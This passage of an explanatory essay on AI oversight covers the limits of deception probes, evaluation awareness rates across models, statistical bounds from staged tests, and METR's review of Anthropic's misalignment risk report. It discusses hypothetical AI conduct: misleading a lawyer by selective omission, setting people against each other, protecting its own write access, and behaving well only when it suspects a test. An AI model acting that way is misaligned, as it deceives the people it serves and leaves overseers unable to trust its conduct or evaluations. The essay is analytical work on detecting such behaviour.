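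Selective truth-telling is even harder to detect. When the assistant tells the lawyer about the officer's jibe but leaves out the offer to compromise, every sentence it writes matches its records. A probe trained on false answers may have learned to recognise statements that the model represents as false, and the briefing contains none. It might instead have learned to recognise attempts to mislead, in which case it could work. High accuracy on ordinary lies doesn't show which it learned, because those lies involve both.

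An investigator could train a probe on better examples by asking the model to brief two people fairly, then to set them against each other using only true facts. But a model that divides people on request may have different activations from one that does it for its own reasons, and nobody could check this because there are no confirmed cases of the second kind.

A positive result wouldn't show the model's purpose either. The probe could respond both to a model following the contractor's secret instruction and to one protecting its own write access, since both are deceiving the lawyer. The board also can't run a probe on a commercial assistant without the supplier's help, because customers normally don't see activations. If the board suspects that the developer wrote the instruction, the people able to investigate would be the suspects.

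### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness weakens every test that depends on how a model behaves, including staged temptations, reruns with the names swapped and most audits. Measurements of this awareness vary widely by method.

| Model | What researchers measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning during simulated hacking exercises | 2% |
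| Claude Mythos 5 | Identified the same exercises as at least partly an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness of a test shaped a real choice, judging by internal activity in audits | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, in an AISI test | 96% |

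The first two rows come from Järviniemi and colleagues. The gap between them suggests that it isn't enough to count only what a model writes unprompted, although the question itself may also have revealed that this was a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested both whether models spontaneously suspect a test and whether they can tell one from real use. When asked, the models could often tell the difference, even if they hadn't brought it up.

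The audit figures, which cheema takes from Anthropic's system card, count only transcripts that a judge scored at least 6 out of 10. A score that high means internal readings tied the awareness to something the model chose to do. This is stricter than counting every passing suspicion, so 43% and 96% can both be right.

Suppose the board gives the assistant 500 staged chances to divide a mock board, and the assistant takes none of them. If all 500 runs are informative, the board can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. But if the assistant suspected a test in 96% of the runs and behaved well for that reason, only 20 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing. With no misconduct in 20 runs, the board can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 14%. That bound would be too pessimistic for a model that behaves the same whether or not it expects a test, as Anthropic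 asks Claude to do. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the model's internal signs that it suspects a test and repeating the runs. When Anthropic did so with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Misconduct in a test is more informative than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking misconduct seriously even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models write this in real use too. The board can also examine the messages the assistant sent before anyone thought of investigating it. These are better evidence than any staged test, and the assistant can't improve them now unless it can edit the log.

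### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Developers have to judge from all this evidence whether a model is safe to use. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the mechanisms used to oversee them. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of Anthropic's later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic treats the fact that nobody has observed a kind of misalignment as evidence that it is absent or rare.

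The strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden aim before anyone checks it. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the checks would expose 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if they would expose 30%.

In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from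 the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas METR had obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation, for a 2025 pilot report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR says no conclusion changed.

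METR's main reason for reassurance is that a model may need considerable skill to cause a catastrophe without being caught. This doesn't help the review board much, because leaving a compromise offer out of a summary takes very little skill.
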